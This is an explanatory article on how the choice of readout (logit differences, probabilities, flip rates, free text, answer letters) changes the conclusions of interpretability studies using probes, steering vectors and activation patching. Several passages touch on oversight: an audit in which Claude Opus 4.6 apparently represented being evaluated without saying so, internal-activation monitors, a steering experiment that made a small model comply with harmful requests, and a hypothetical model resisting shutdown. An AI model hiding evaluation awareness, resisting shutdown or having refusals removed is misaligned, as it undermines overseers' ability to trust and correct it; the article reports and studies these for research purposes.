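# How the choice of behavioral readout shapes conclusions about the internals of language models

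## What is measured when a model's internals are changed

A behavioral readout is the procedure that turns a language model's output into the number or label that a study reports. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what neural networks compute internally, often change something inside a model and measure how its answers change. Others read something inside the model and compare it with the answers. Both methods need a readout. A study can make the model pick an option from a list, grade a paragraph it wrote freely, look at the raw scores behind "yes" and "no", or let it reason before it answers. The same intervention can appear to fail under one readout and succeed under another.

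The choice of behavioral readout now matters in practice. Lindsey (2026) writes in *Interpretability team priorities update* that researchers at the AI company Anthropic worry about relying on outputs and written reasoning to catch problems, because models now do more of their thinking without words. Anthropic already runs monitors built on internal activity in production, but they are not yet reliable enough to be the primary defense. Many commercial interfaces limit or hide the raw scores and the unedited reasoning, so outsiders who want to compare a model's internals with its behavior may have only the finished text as a record of that behavior.

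### From activations to text

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token of the prompt into a vector, a long list of numbers, and passes the vectors through a stack of layers. The numbers at a given layer and token position are the model's activations. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Locate, Steer, and Improve*, a survey of interpretability methods, describe the running vector at each position, the residual stream, as the channel that connects the model's parts. Each layer contains an attention block, which brings in information from other positions, and a feed-forward block, which works on each position separately. Both add their results to the stream:

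next layer's vector = this layer's vector + attention output + feed-forward output

Because the parts add up, a researcher can add one more vector, and the later layers will process it along with everything else.

After the last layer the model multiplies the final vector by a fixed table of numbers, the unembedding matrix, which has one row for every token in the vocabulary. The result is one raw score per token, the logit. The softmax function then turns the logits z into probabilities that sum to one:

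p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Text appears only when a decoding rule picks a token. Greedy decoding picks the most likely token, while sampling draws one at random according to the model's probabilities. The model appends the chosen token to the prompt and runs again to get the next one.

*When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (Villuri, Shaik and Doboli, 2026) describes how information can be lost between a model's final vector and its one-word answer when only YES and NO are allowed. The answer depends only on the margin m = u · h, where h is the final vector and u is the YES row of the unembedding matrix minus the NO row. The model answers YES whenever m is above zero, whether it is 0.1 or 10. Computing the margin from the vector, and then the answer from the margin, can lose information about which answer is correct but cannot add any.

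### Reading and changing activations

A probe is a small classifier trained to predict a label from a language model's activations, without changing the model itself. A common form is logistic regression, which multiplies each activation by a learned weight, adds the products and a constant, and converts the sum into a probability. Studies often score a probe by its AUROC (or AUC), the probability that it ranks a randomly chosen positive case above a randomly chosen negative one. A score of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. A high score is evidence that the activations contain information about the label, but as Zhang and colleagues warn, it does not show that the model uses that information.

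To test whether a model uses an internal representation, a researcher has to intervene on it. One way is to add a steering vector, a direction in activation space, to push behavior one way. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) describes a typical method. The researchers split 100 items into training and test halves, took the average activation at layer 40 for the items they labelled "derail", subtracted the average for the others, and scaled the difference to length one. While the model wrote its response to each test prompt, they added this vector at every token position, multiplied by a strength α that could be positive or negative. They used greedy decoding, so outputs for the same prompt could differ only because of α, and the control run set α to zero. A judging pipeline then classified the texts.

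Activation patching replaces some of a model's activations with values from another run of the same model. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives an example in which the researcher runs the model on "The Louvre is in" and saves the activations. The researcher then runs it on "The Colosseum is in", overwriting some of its activations with the saved values, and checks how the logits for "Paris" and "Rome" change. The two prompts differ only in the landmark, so a shift towards "Paris" suggests that the patch hit a place where the model handles the landmark and what it recalls about it. Copying activations from a run that shows the behavior into one that doesn't tests whether they are enough to restore it, while copying in the other direction tests whether the behavior needs them.

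### The readout inside the effect

Zhang and colleagues define the causal effect of an internal object as a difference between two runs. With R for the readout, it comes to this:

effect = R(changed model) − R(unchanged model)

Both terms in the subtraction are values of R, so "this layer has no effect on the answer" means only that changing the layer did not change R. Even for a single token, there are many choices of R. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) lists the logit or probability of the right answer, the difference between the right answer and a wrong one, and the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which compares the whole output distribution before and after the change. Heimersheim and Nanda think the choice can significantly change how one interprets a patching result.

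*Gathered, Not Admitted* (2026) patched three components of a model with activations from a donor run and measured the effect of each patch in two ways. The first used a lens, a method that translates a middle layer's activations into scores for words. The three patches had nearly equal effects on the lens reading, at +1.83, +1.68 and +1.63. The second measure was the output margin of the donor's answer over the distractors, where the same patches scored +2.56, +0.44 and +0.35. The components would seem about equally important from the lens alone, but the first had a much larger effect on the margin. A flip rate, the share of cases in which the final answer changes, would have been even less informative about the two weaker patches, because it cannot distinguish a patch that does nothing from one that raises the donor's answer without making it the top answer.

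Different readouts can give very different verdicts on the same intervention, as in this invented example. Suppose a researcher has a steering vector for caution and asks a model whether rice left out overnight is safe to eat, instructing it to answer only "Yes" or "No". The logits for "Yes" and "No" are 6 and 3 without the vector and 5 and 4 with it, and all other tokens have negligible probability. The researcher also asks the question without the one-word instruction, samples 100 replies with the vector and 100 without it, and has a second language model, an LLM judge, count the replies that advise against eating the rice.

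| Readout | Without the vector | With the vector | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logit of "No" minus logit of "Yes" | −3 | −1 | +2 |
| Probability of "No" | 5% | 27% | +22 points |
| Greedy one-word answer | Yes | Yes | none |
| Free replies that advise against eating | 10 of 100 | 60 of 100 | +50 points |

A paper that reported only the third row would conclude that the vector does not work, while one that reported only the fourth would recommend it.

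### Scoring choices and elicitation choices

The first three rows of the table come from the same prompt and the same pair of computations, and anyone with the four logits can calculate all three results. Picking among them is a scoring choice, meaning that each readout has the form g(z), where the logits z stay the same and only the function g differs. When two such readouts disagree, the disagreement follows from arithmetic, such as the way softmax stretches some differences and flattens others, and is not evidence that the model did two different things. Scoring choices are also easy to check against each other. Heimersheim and Nanda advise computing several metrics, since each takes little extra computation once the model has run.

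*Beyond Behavioural Trade-Offs* (2026) steered a model that had to choose between options named by digits, and measured how closely the choice of "2" followed the strength of the steering. The correlation was 0.198 when the choice was measured as the probability of "2" among all tokens in the vocabulary, and 0.938 when only "2" and "3" were counted. Both figures are correct. They differ because the steering mainly moved probability between the two digits and did little to change the probability of "2" relative to the rest of the vocabulary. Someone who had only the lower figure might have discarded a vector that worked as intended.

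The fourth row is different because it changes the elicitation, which is how the researcher asks the question. A new instruction, a list of options or room to reason puts different tokens into the model, which produce different activations. The model therefore adds the same steering vector to different activations. If the results now disagree, the model may really behave differently in the two settings, and no conversion formula will turn one result into the other.

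Changing how a model's answer is elicited can change very little of substance. Villuri and colleagues gave a model of 0.6 billion parameters a set of premises and a candidate conclusion, and asked whether the conclusion followed, YES or NO. Half of the 1,200 conclusions were valid, but the model always answered YES, so its accuracy was 50%. Its margins tended to be higher for valid conclusions, but all of them were above the cutoff of zero. Rescoring the same answers with a better cutoff raised accuracy to 81.0%. Eliciting new answers with four worked examples in the prompt raised it to 81.4%. The examples had mostly the same effect as a new cutoff, since they moved the average margin from 4.64 standard deviations above the cutoff to 0.01 and left the ranking of the trials largely intact (rank correlation 0.79).

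The same model scored 90.2% when allowed to reason at length, well above what any cutoff on the original margins could reach. Villuri and colleagues consider this consistent with reasoning adding computation, but they leave the mechanism open. When a change in elicitation changes the result, there is reason to suspect a real difference in the model, but one still has to check whether rescoring would have produced the same change.

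### Why sampled text falls between the two

Sampling a single token is a noisy way to score a model's output. The model has finished its computation and the probabilities are fixed before the draw, so a token "No" with a 27% probability will come up in roughly 27 of 100 draws.

With the second token this stops being true. The model has to run again, and its input now includes the token it has just drawn. The probability of a whole reply is a product,

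p(reply) = p(token 1) × p(token 2, given token 1) × p(token 3, given tokens 1 and 2) × …

and every factor after the first depends on what came before. If one run opens with "Yes" and another with "It depends", the two soon have different activations throughout, although prompt, weights and steering vector are identical. An intervention then acts along two routes. It changes the scores at each position directly, and it changes the text that the model goes on to read. Greedy decoding takes away the chance but keeps the second route, since a nudge that flips one early token can redirect everything after it.

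Sampling a reply resembles a scoring choice because the prompt stays the same, but it also resembles an elicitation choice because the model computes something new. Villuri and colleagues tested an 8-billion-parameter model both ways on the same prompt. The model was right on 94.3% of the trials when they restricted the decoder to the two answer tokens, and on 84.8% when they let it write freely. In 113 of the 1,200 free-text replies, neither YES nor NO appeared, and the scoring rule counted these as errors. Accuracy on the replies with a usable answer was 93.7%, so much of the apparent weakness in logic was a failure to produce the requested word.

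### The internal-behavioral gap

An internal-behavioral gap is a difference between what can be read from a model's activations and what its outputs show. *Causal Tongue-Tie* (2026), a study of whether models can tell the direction of cause and effect, writes it as a formula:

gap = accuracy of the probe − accuracy of the model's own Yes/No probabilities

The researchers compute both accuracies on the same items. They choose the probe's layer using one class of items and hold out the others. They use the word "encode" only if the probe's answer reverses when the causal direction in the item reverses, and if control directions, including a random one, do no better than chance.

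An effect compares two states of the model using the same readout, so a constant bias in the readout cancels out. A gap compares two readouts of the same state, and their biases may not cancel.

Gaps between internals and output also occur in frontier models. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, trained a tool that describes activations in words and used it to audit Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 before release. They found cases in which the model internally represented that it was being evaluated but did not mention this in its output, and they corroborated the findings with independent methods.

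One explanation for a gap is that the model fails to use what it represents. *Representation Without Control* (2026) describes how a direction in the activations can carry information about a variable without causally affecting the output. The problem may also arise at the last step. *Wrong Prediction, Right Answer* (2026) points out that the unembedding matrix is a single fixed linear map, which can distort a more complicated structure in the final vector. *Interpretability without actionability*, a 2026 study of clinical triage, reports such a gap, with near-perfect internal representations and errors that its interventions could not correct. If this explanation is right, better scoring of the same outputs should leave most of the gap in place.

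The rival explanation is that the probe and the model's answer are measured differently. A researcher trains the probe on correct labels, picks a favorable layer and gives the probe its own cutoff, whereas the model's answer depends on whatever cutoff the prompt produces. The probe can also succeed by using statistical features that the model doesn't use to reach its answer. Villuri and colleagues found signs of this when they removed the premises from their logic task, which left nothing to reason from. A probe still separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUROC of 0.817, compared with 0.962 when the premises were included, so much of the signal was in the candidate sentences themselves.

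As a rough estimate, most of the gap between the probe and the model's answers in their 0.6-billion-parameter model could be found and repaired without access to the internals, but a small part could not. The probe reached 89.8% accuracy and the model's answers 50.0%, a difference of about 40 points, and the new cutoff alone recovered 31 of them. The probe also ranked examples better, with an AUROC of 0.964 compared with 0.887 for the model's own margin. At 8 billion parameters, this AUROC difference had shrunk to 0.008, barely distinguishable from zero.

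The misplaced cutoff is still a fact about the model, because anyone who asked it the 1,200 questions would have received YES every time, however good the underlying margins were. For this task, the comparison rules out the stronger reading that the verdict is mostly hidden where only a probe can reach it. It cannot settle what lies behind the unspoken beliefs in Opus 4.6, because the task was synthetic and the largest model had 8 billion parameters. The behavior in question there is also the model leaving something unsaid, so there is no YES-NO margin to recalibrate.

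## Logits, probabilities and changed answers

A study can score the same result by the change in the logits, the gain in probability or the share of changed answers. Exact formulas connect these three scores and predict when they will disagree.

### One shift from three starting points

Suppose a model chooses between two answers, A and B, with logits a and b, and every other token has negligible probability. Softmax then gives A the probability exp(a) / (exp(a) + exp(b)). Dividing top and bottom by exp(a) leaves a formula that depends only on the logit difference d = a − b:

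p = 1 / (1 + exp(−d))

The curve is S-shaped, nearly flat when p is close to 0 or 1 and steepest at d = 0, where the greedy answer switches from B to A. Solving for d gives d = ln(p / (1 − p)), the logarithm of the odds on A. Adding 3 to d therefore multiplies those odds by exp(3), or about 20, whatever the starting value of d. The change in p does depend on the starting value, as three prompts with the same shift of +3 show.

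| Logit difference | Probability of A | Gain in probability | Gain in log probability | Greedy answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4 to −1 | 1.8% to 26.9% | 25.1 points | 2.70 | stays B |
| −1 to +2 | 26.9% to 88.1% | 61.2 points | 1.19 | changes from B to A |
| +3 to +6 | 95.3% to 99.8% | 4.5 points | 0.05 | stays A |

A study that counted changed answers would report that the intervention worked on one of the three prompts. The average gain in probability would be 30 points, with two thirds of the total gain coming from the middle prompt. The logit difference would change by the same amount on all three.

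For a small shift, the change in p is about p(1 − p) times the change in d. That factor is 0.25 at a probability of 50% and 0.01 at 1% or 99%. For the logarithm of p the factor is 1 − p, so log probability changes almost as much as d when A is unlikely and very little when A is very likely. The small gain in the last row could still matter to someone who samples many answers, because the probability of B falls from 4.7% to 0.25%.

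Heimersheim and Nanda argue that logits are the natural unit for measuring what each part of a transformer contributes. Each part adds to the residual stream, so it also adds some amount to d, apart from a normalization step near the end. They imagine a component that always subtracts 1 from the logit of a repeated name. It moves d by 1 in favor of the other name on every prompt, but its effect on the probability depends on what the rest of the model has contributed. They estimate that adding 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 point or by 40. On the probability scale, two independent additions can also appear to reinforce each other. They acknowledge that some components may respond to the current logit difference, in which case their contribution varies on the logit scale too.

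### What each patching metric misses

The choice of scale matters a great deal in activation patching, where researchers patch hundreds of components one at a time and rank them by effect. In a common design, the activations come from a clean prompt such as "The Eiffel Tower is in" and go into a corrupted one such as "The Colosseum is in". Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, define three measures of how far a patch moves the output back towards "Paris", where LD stands for the logit of "Paris" minus the logit of "Rome":

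probability effect = P(Paris) in the patched run − P(Paris) in the corrupted run

logit-difference effect = (LD patched − LD corrupted) / (LD clean − LD corrupted)

KL effect = KL(clean, corrupted) − KL(clean, patched)

The logit-difference effect is 0 when the patch restores nothing and 1 when it restores the clean value. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence effect is positive when the patch brings the whole output distribution closer to that of the clean run.

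The logit difference doesn't change when both answers' logits rise equally, which is usually what the researcher wants. But it can rise either because "Paris" gained or because "Rome" lost, and Heimersheim and Nanda warn that this can produce false positives. The corrupted model is typically confident in "Rome", so a patch that only damages the model and flattens its output will lower the logit for "Rome" and look like a partial recovery of "Paris". They advise checking the two answers separately.

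Log probability and probability are less prone to that error, since a broken model does not assign high probability to "Paris". But neither shows whether a component promotes "Paris" specifically, promotes city names in general, or suppresses a competitor. Both also barely change when the probability is near one, and probability barely changes near zero too.

Rank and accuracy change only when the answer crosses a threshold. If ten components each contribute a tenth of the increase needed to cross it, these metrics may attribute the whole effect to whichever component completes the crossing. Heimersheim and Nanda plot the metrics layer by layer for GPT-2 medium, an early OpenAI model, as it completes a sentence about the Eiffel Tower. The rank of the right answer jumps around layer 15 and is otherwise insensitive to changes between layers. The probability jumps around layer 17, although the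 logit difference rises only modestly there, and saturates soon afterwards.

KL divergence is useful when there is no obvious pair of answers to compare. But it also includes changes unrelated to the task, and you cannot tell from its value alone which tokens' probabilities changed.

Probability is particularly likely to miss components that make the right answer less likely. Wang and colleagues (2023) found two such attention heads in GPT-2 small, in a task where the model reads "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to" and should continue with "Mary". Zhang and Nanda corrupted the prompts by swapping the second "John" for "Mary", patched one head at a time, and flagged a head if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the mean. In the corrupted runs, the original answer had an average probability of only 0.03. A patch could therefore lower the average by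 at most 0.03, and had to lower it by 0.027, or nine tenths, for the head to be flagged as negative. One of the two known heads lowered it by only 0.022 and was missed, although the logit difference flagged both.

A harsher corruption that replaced all the names lowered the original answer's probability to 0.0005. The logit difference still detected both heads, but probability detected neither. KL divergence detected both heads when Zhang and Nanda corrupted the repeated name, but neither when they put random names in the opening clause instead.

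The metrics agree more closely about the most important components. In a four-layer model that completes Python documentation, the logit difference flagged seven combinations of head and position under token replacement, KL divergence flagged three, and probability flagged two. Those two appeared under every metric and both kinds of corruption, and they usually had the largest effects. A researcher looking for only the strongest components may therefore get much the same list from any of these metrics, but the lists will differ for a researcher looking for the whole mechanism.

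### Where GPT-2 XL recalls a fact

Zhang and Nanda's main test of the choice between logits and probabilities concerns a well-known claim by Meng and colleagues (2022), who proposed that models retrieve a fact in their middle feed-forward layers while processing the last token of the subject. Zhang and Nanda built 145 pairs of factual prompts and patched five adjacent feed-forward layers of GPT-2 XL at a time, at every token position. They corrupted the subject by replacing it with another subject or by adding random numbers (Gaussian noise) to its token vectors.

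They then summed the effects over all layers at the last subject token and divided by the same sum for the middle subject tokens. A ratio above 1 means that the last subject token had the larger total effect.

| Corruption | Ratio measured in probability | Ratio measured in logit difference |
|---|---|---|
| Replaced subject | 4.33 | 1.22 |
| Gaussian noise | 1.74 | 0.77 |

With replaced subjects, the last token dominates when the effect is measured in probability, but its lead is small when the same runs are measured in logit difference. With noise, the order in logit difference reverses. Changing the metric altered the ratio by a factor of 3.5 in the first row and 2.3 in the second, while changing the corruption altered it by factors of 2.5 and 1.6. Unlike the corruption, the metric does not affect what the model computes, only how the researcher scores it.

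The S-shaped curve probably explains why the picture is sharper in probability. On its clean prompts, GPT-2 XL favored the right answer over the rival by 6.85 logits on average. Each prompt in a pair also served as the corruption of the other, so a corrupted run starts out favoring the rival by about 7 logits. If only two answers competed, a patch that added 3 logits would raise the probability of the right one from 0.1% to 1.8%, and a patch that added 6 would raise it to 26.9%. Doubling the contribution in logits therefore makes the increase in probability roughly sixteen times as large.

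The two-answer formula is only a guide here, because other tokens also receive some of the probability. A lead of 6.85 logits over a single rival would mean a probability of 99.9%, but GPT-2 XL gave the right token an average probability of 49.0%. Zhang and Nanda found the same tendency with other window sizes and in GPT-J, the largest model they tested, which has 6 billion parameters.

A relative measure can also exaggerate effects. In an arithmetic task, Zhang and Nanda tried a metric from earlier work whose main term divides the gain in the right answer's probability by that answer's probability in the corrupted run. The metric produced an extremely sharp peak at certain layers. They traced the peak to the denominator, which was usually tiny and so magnified small differences between layers.

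They recommend using the logit difference and generally avoiding probability. When metrics disagree, Heimersheim and Nanda also trust the logit difference most, because it allows a controlled comparison between chosen answers, is close to linear in the residual stream, and registers contributions from components that do not change the answer on their own. They still consider accuracy useful for confirming a finished account of a mechanism, since what matters then may be whether the model gets the question right. These are good reasons, but the two recommendations are not independent, because Neel Nanda is an author of both papers.

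These results don't establish where GPT-2 XL stores its facts, because there is no known answer to check the ratios against. Probability is a sensible measure of which single patch can restore the answer "Paris". The logit difference is better for comparing the relative contributions of many parts, so it is the better measure for judging whether recall is concentrated at one token.

### Half an effect and almost no flips

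A flip rate can miss even a large and consistent effect. Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, returned to the task with John and Mary and patched GPT-2 small with activations from sentences that listed the two names in the opposite order. The aim was to make the model give the wrong name. They scored each patch by its fractional logit difference decrease:

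fractional decrease = 1 − (logit difference after the patch / logit difference before it)

At 0% nothing has changed, at 100% the two names score equally, and above 100% the wrong name scores higher. They also reported interchange accuracy, the share of patches after which the model predicted the wrong name.

| What they patched | Fractional decrease | Interchange accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| A whole feed-forward layer | −8% | 0.0% |
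| One trained direction in that layer | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The whole residual stream | 123.6% | 54.8% |
| One trained direction in the residual stream | 140.7% | 74.8% |

The second row follows from the position of the threshold. Before patching, the model favored the right name by about 3.5 logits on average. Patching removes 46.7% of that lead, leaving about 1.9 logits, and the probability of the right name, counting only the two names, falls from 97% to 87%. Nearly every answer stays the same. Makelov and colleagues prefer the fractional decrease because several components often carry the same signal, and three of this strength together would reliably change the prediction.

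However, an average can also mislead. Another direction, derived from the attention heads that copy names, had a fractional decrease of 111.5% but an interchange accuracy of only 45.1%. The average logit difference had changed sign, yet the model gave the wrong name less than half the time. Researchers also need the flip rate to know how often a user would see a different answer.

The direction in the feed-forward layer also shows that a sensitive metric can do little to help interpret an effect. Makelov and colleagues present the direction as an illusion. Part of it varies with the order of the names but has no influence on the output, while the remaining part can influence the output but normally hardly varies. Patching along both at once uses variation in the first part to activate a pathway that is normally dormant. When they removed the part without influence, the fractional decrease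 in logit difference dropped from 46.7% to 13.5%. Patching the entire layer did not push the model towards the wrong name at all. Someone who looked only at the flip rate would have dismissed the direction. They would have been right that it isn't part of the model's usual mechanism, but for a bad reason, since the logit difference correctly showed that the patch had a substantial effect. It took further interventions to find out that the model does not normally work that way.

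### Two metrics with nearly the same map

Different metrics sometimes agree. In *Weight Patching*, Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026) studied which parts of a model enable it to follow instructions. With the prompt fixed, they copied the weights of one attention head or feed-forward neuron at a time from an instruction-tuned model into its base version and measured how much of the tuned model's state this recovered.

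They usually use an internal metric. They average the difference between activations with and without an instruction to get a direction for that instruction, then measure how similar the patched model's activation is to that direction. They chose this metric because a single token gives little information about an instruction such as "write everything in capitals", which the model has to obey throughout its reply. As a check, they repeated the analysis on Llama-3.1-8B with KL divergence on the output distribution. The two metrics gave "nearly identical" maps of important components, with a high overlap among the top 20 heads and the top 200 neurons.

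The overlap is reassuring for this task, and it fits the results from the smaller models better than it may seem to. Both metrics are continuous, so neither has a threshold as a flip rate does, and neither depends on a single token's probability near zero. The overlap is also among top-ranked components, where Zhang and Nanda's metrics agreed too.

The test was also favorable because Sun and colleagues used only the six instruction types for which they could extract a direction that reliably restored the behavior. They left out the others in the benchmark because their directions were too weak. An internal direction and the output are most likely to change together in the six they kept. The comparison of maps covers one of those six, on one model. It shows that a localization result can hold when the metric changes, but it offers little help in predicting which results will.

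### Steering towards the token that gets the score

A metric based on one answer token may also favor some interventions over others. In *Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed*, Billa (2026) looked for a low-compute way to predict whether a steering vector will work. The test uses the logit lens, which applies the model's final unembedding matrix to a middle layer as if it were the last. For each layer, Billa counted how often the right answer was already the top-scoring token.

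Billa again computed each steering vector as a difference of average activations, this time between prompts with a chosen target answer and the other prompts, and added it when running the model on those other prompts. Billa measured success by the increase in the target token's probability. Across 24 pairs of concepts, such as Europe and Asia or metal and wood, the best logit-lens accuracy in any layer had a rank correlation of 0.86 to 0.91 with the largest steering effect on five models.

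The explanation is close to the additive picture of logits. If the steps from a layer to the output are roughly linear, then

scores(h + v) ≈ scores(h) + scores(v)

where h is the activation, v is the steering vector, and "scores" means passing a vector through the final normalization and the unembedding matrix. The vector's own score for the target token is then roughly what steering adds to that token's logit. This score correlated with the gain in probability at 0.73 to 0.84 on three models. The vector for odd and even numbers is a telling failure. The model held some usable information about the distinction, but thousands of other tokens scored higher than "odd" when Billa projected the vector onto the vocabulary, and steering raised the probability of "odd" by less than one point.

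Some of the headline correlation comes from concepts with near-zero logit-lens accuracy and almost no steering effect. Among concepts with an accuracy above 0.1, the correlation was 0.84 to 0.93 on three models but only about 0.5 on Pythia-2.8B and Gemma-2-2B. Billa reports both sets of figures.

For the pair "he" and "she", Billa reports a probability gain of only 0.012 despite good logit-lens accuracy, and suggests that a starting probability of about 0.4 left little room for improvement. That starting point cannot explain the small gain, because the curve of probability against logit is almost at its steepest there, and one extra logit for "she" would raise its probability to about 0.64. A gain of 0.012 would mean that the vector hardly moved the logit. However, the paper's full table gives a gain of 0.151 for the same pair, so this may not be a failure.

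Scoring by token must to some extent favor vectors that point at the token, because both the predictor and the outcome depend on how the unembedding matrix treats that one word. If the target is "Paris", a vector that makes the model write "the French capital" would score low, while one that only promotes the word "Paris" would get full marks. Switching from probability to logits would remove the distortion from the curve but not this preference, since the projection is itself an estimate of the change in the logit.

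The result could have been different, since a vector added in a middle layer could have worked through the layers that follow even if it did not point at the answer when projected directly. For the factual concepts in Gemma-2-2B, it generally did not. Simple probes separated the concepts with more than 93% accuracy at every layer, yet steering had almost no effect until the last few. For sequences such as the months of the year, steering at the layer where the probe did best gave a gain of 0.004, compared with 0.350 at the best layer for steering. It is safer to conclude from Billa's evidence that adding the average difference at the probe's best layer does not raise the probability of the answer than to conclude that the model holds knowledge it cannot use.

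Billa also looked at longer completions, and the effects carried over into the text. When steered in a late layer with a vector from London towards Paris, Gemma-2-2B placed Big Ben in "the heart of Paris". The same method in the middle layer left the completions unchanged. But the target was still a single word, and some outputs suggest that the vector mainly inserted that word. For example, when asked to complete "The capital of England is", the steered model wrote that the capital of France is Paris.

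A small experiment on refusal is more informative because success isn't defined by a single word. In Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct, steering against refusal worked from the middle layer onwards, and at a late layer the model began to comply with harmful requests it had refused before. Billa predicted these effects from how well the steering direction separated harmful from harmless prompts, so the experiment did not test whether it matters that the direction points at a token. The results suggest that the advice to steer where the answer token is already visible may apply mainly to behaviors scored by one token.

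## Multiple-choice and open-ended tests of steering

The letter in a multiple-choice answer is an extreme case of a behavior scored by one token, because "B" means whatever option the researcher has put next to it, while a word like "Paris" means much the same in every prompt. To answer with a letter, a model has to favor one of the options and also keep track of which letter belongs to it. Adding options to a question is therefore an elicitation choice, and a steering vector can help or disrupt the model's tracking of letters without changing the behavior of interest.

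### From an option to its letter

*Answer, Assemble, Ace* (Wiegreffe, Tafjord et al., 2024) isolated this extra work with a task that needs no knowledge. The prompt reads "Corn is yellow. What color is corn?", followed by four colors labeled A to D, and the model has to give the letter next to "yellow". Matching a letter to its option is called symbol binding. Without the options, every model tested named the color correctly every time. Some of them did poorly when they had to answer with a letter, so the format alone caused those errors. The accuracy of Olmo 7B, an open model, on the letter version jumped from near chance to near 100% between 80,000 and 100,000 training steps, when it still did badly on harder benchmarks.

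Wiegreffe and colleagues then used activation patching to find where the answer letter comes from. They ran a model on two versions of a question that listed the right option in different positions, and copied the activation at the last token from one run into the other, one layer at a time. In the instruction-tuned version of Olmo 7B, patching layer 24 of 32 switched the answer to the other run's letter, while patching an earlier layer left the answer unchanged. They traced the effect at layer 24 to a single attention head.

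With the unusual labels Q, Z, R and X, the new letter won only from layer 29 onwards. In earlier layers, the logit lens showed noticeable probability on A, B, C and D, although none of them were labels in the prompt. Layer 29 was also decisive when the right option stayed in the same position and only its label changed, from a letter to a number. Wiegreffe and colleagues suggest that layer 24 may carry the position of the answer and layer 29 the symbol at that position. Qwen 2.5 1.5B also switched from the usual letters to the unusual ones in its late layers. With ordinary labels, it favored A in its early layers.

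These experiments all concern the last token of the prompt. Wong, Nouwen and Gatt (2026) examined earlier tokens in *When Models Decide and When They Bind*. They gave Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-8B four-option school science questions from a set of 2,365, and trained probes to identify the right option. Some probes used the activations at the line break after the last option, and others used those at the tokens of "Answer: (", which came next. In the middle layers, the probes at the line break reached high accuracy before the model had processed the cue to answer.

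A probe might succeed by detecting the option or by detecting its letter. To separate the two, Wong and colleagues randomly reassigned the letters, kept the options in the same order, and tested the probes without retraining them. At the line break, the probes still predicted the correct option's position but not its new letter. In the late layers just before the answer, they predicted the letter almost perfectly but no longer predicted the position. Wong and colleagues conclude that a model first selects an option by its content, soon after reading the list, and binds that option to a letter only when it is about to emit one.

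Patching supports part of this account by showing that the model's assessments of individual options affect which letter it outputs. Wong and colleagues also trained a probe that scores each option separately as right or wrong. Altering the activations only along this probe's direction, they gave a wrong option the score that the option with the same letter had received in another run, where it was right, and made the reverse change to the right option. The logit of the wrong option's letter moved 75% to 87% of the way to its value in the other run in Llama, and 38% to 45% of the way in Qwen.

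The evidence for an early overall choice is weaker. Wong and colleagues patched the directions that identify the winning option and found a negligible effect at the line break after the list and a large effect only at the opening parenthesis before the letter. A probe can find a winner at the line break, but the model may not use that information there. It could compare the options' scores again when it produces the letter. Both models are small, and Wong and colleagues used a single prompt layout.

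### What a letter score combines

An intervention can act on the selection of an option, on the binding of that option to its letter, or on a preference for one letter whatever it stands for. A simplified formula shows how these combine. Let d be the logit of the letter next to the behavior-matching option minus the logit of the other letter:

d = k · c + b, if the matching option is A

d = k · c − b, if the matching option is B

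Here c is the model's preference for the content of the matching option, and b is its preference for the letter A. The factor k is how well the model carries its content preference over to the letter, from 0 (not at all) to 1 (fully). Real binding is unlikely to be a simple multiplication, but the formula is enough to show what a balanced set of questions can correct.

If the matching option is A in half of the questions and B in the other half, b cancels out of the average, so a vector that only makes the model say "A" more often leaves the average logit difference unchanged. Balancing cannot separate k from c, because both letters give the same product. Suppose a model resists being shut down and gives the cooperative option a probability of 20%. A vector that destroyed binding would make the model choose letters without regard to the options they label, and the score would rise to 50%.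 This would count as a 30-point gain in corrigibility, the willingness to accept correction or shutdown, even though the model's preference had not changed.

Letter preference can still affect individual questions. If a vector changes b by more than it changes k · c, it will push the answers to half of the questions in the wrong direction even as the average improves.

### Vectors built from answer letters

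The most common way to build steering vectors for behaviors such as corrigibility uses these same letters. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2023) introduced the method, usually shortened to CAA. The researcher takes a question with two options, one of which shows the behavior, and makes two copies. One ends with the letter of the option that shows the behavior and the other with the letter of the alternative, so the copies differ by a single token. The steering vector is the difference between the activations at the two letters at a chosen layer, averaged over hundreds of questions. When the model answers a new question, the researcher adds the vector at every position after the prompt.

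*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) builds its vectors from the same kind of pair. This design helps because the question and both options are identical in the two copies, so their direct contribution cancels. Two free-text answers would also differ in length, wording and style.

The usual test then presents new questions in the same layout and compares the scores of the same letters at the same token position. The activation at a letter may contain whatever the model uses to connect letters with options, along with any representation of the behavior. A high score on held-out questions is evidence that the vector works on new questions, but it doesn't show whether the vector works without answer options. The forum post *steering llama 2 with contrastive activation additions* tests generalization to free text separately, with Anthropic's Claude 2 as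 the judge of the completions.

Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, found that vectors of this kind affect which answer letter the model favors. They steered Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat on 40 datasets, and randomized which letter marked the matching option so that the vector would not just encode "A" against "B". They measured steerability as the slope of the logit difference d against the steering strength. In many datasets the slope still depended heavily on whether the matching option was A or B, and the favored letter varied between datasets. In several datasets, steering moved d in the wrong direction on almost half of the questions.

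That is roughly the pattern to expect when a vector changes letter preference more than content preference. This is only part of the explanation, since the letters, or "Yes" and "No" where those were also options, accounted for much of the variation in some datasets but little in others. Tan and colleagues also point out that recalibrating the model's letter preferences would not help, because calibration corrects the answers a model gives before steering, and the bias they found is in how far steering moves those answers.

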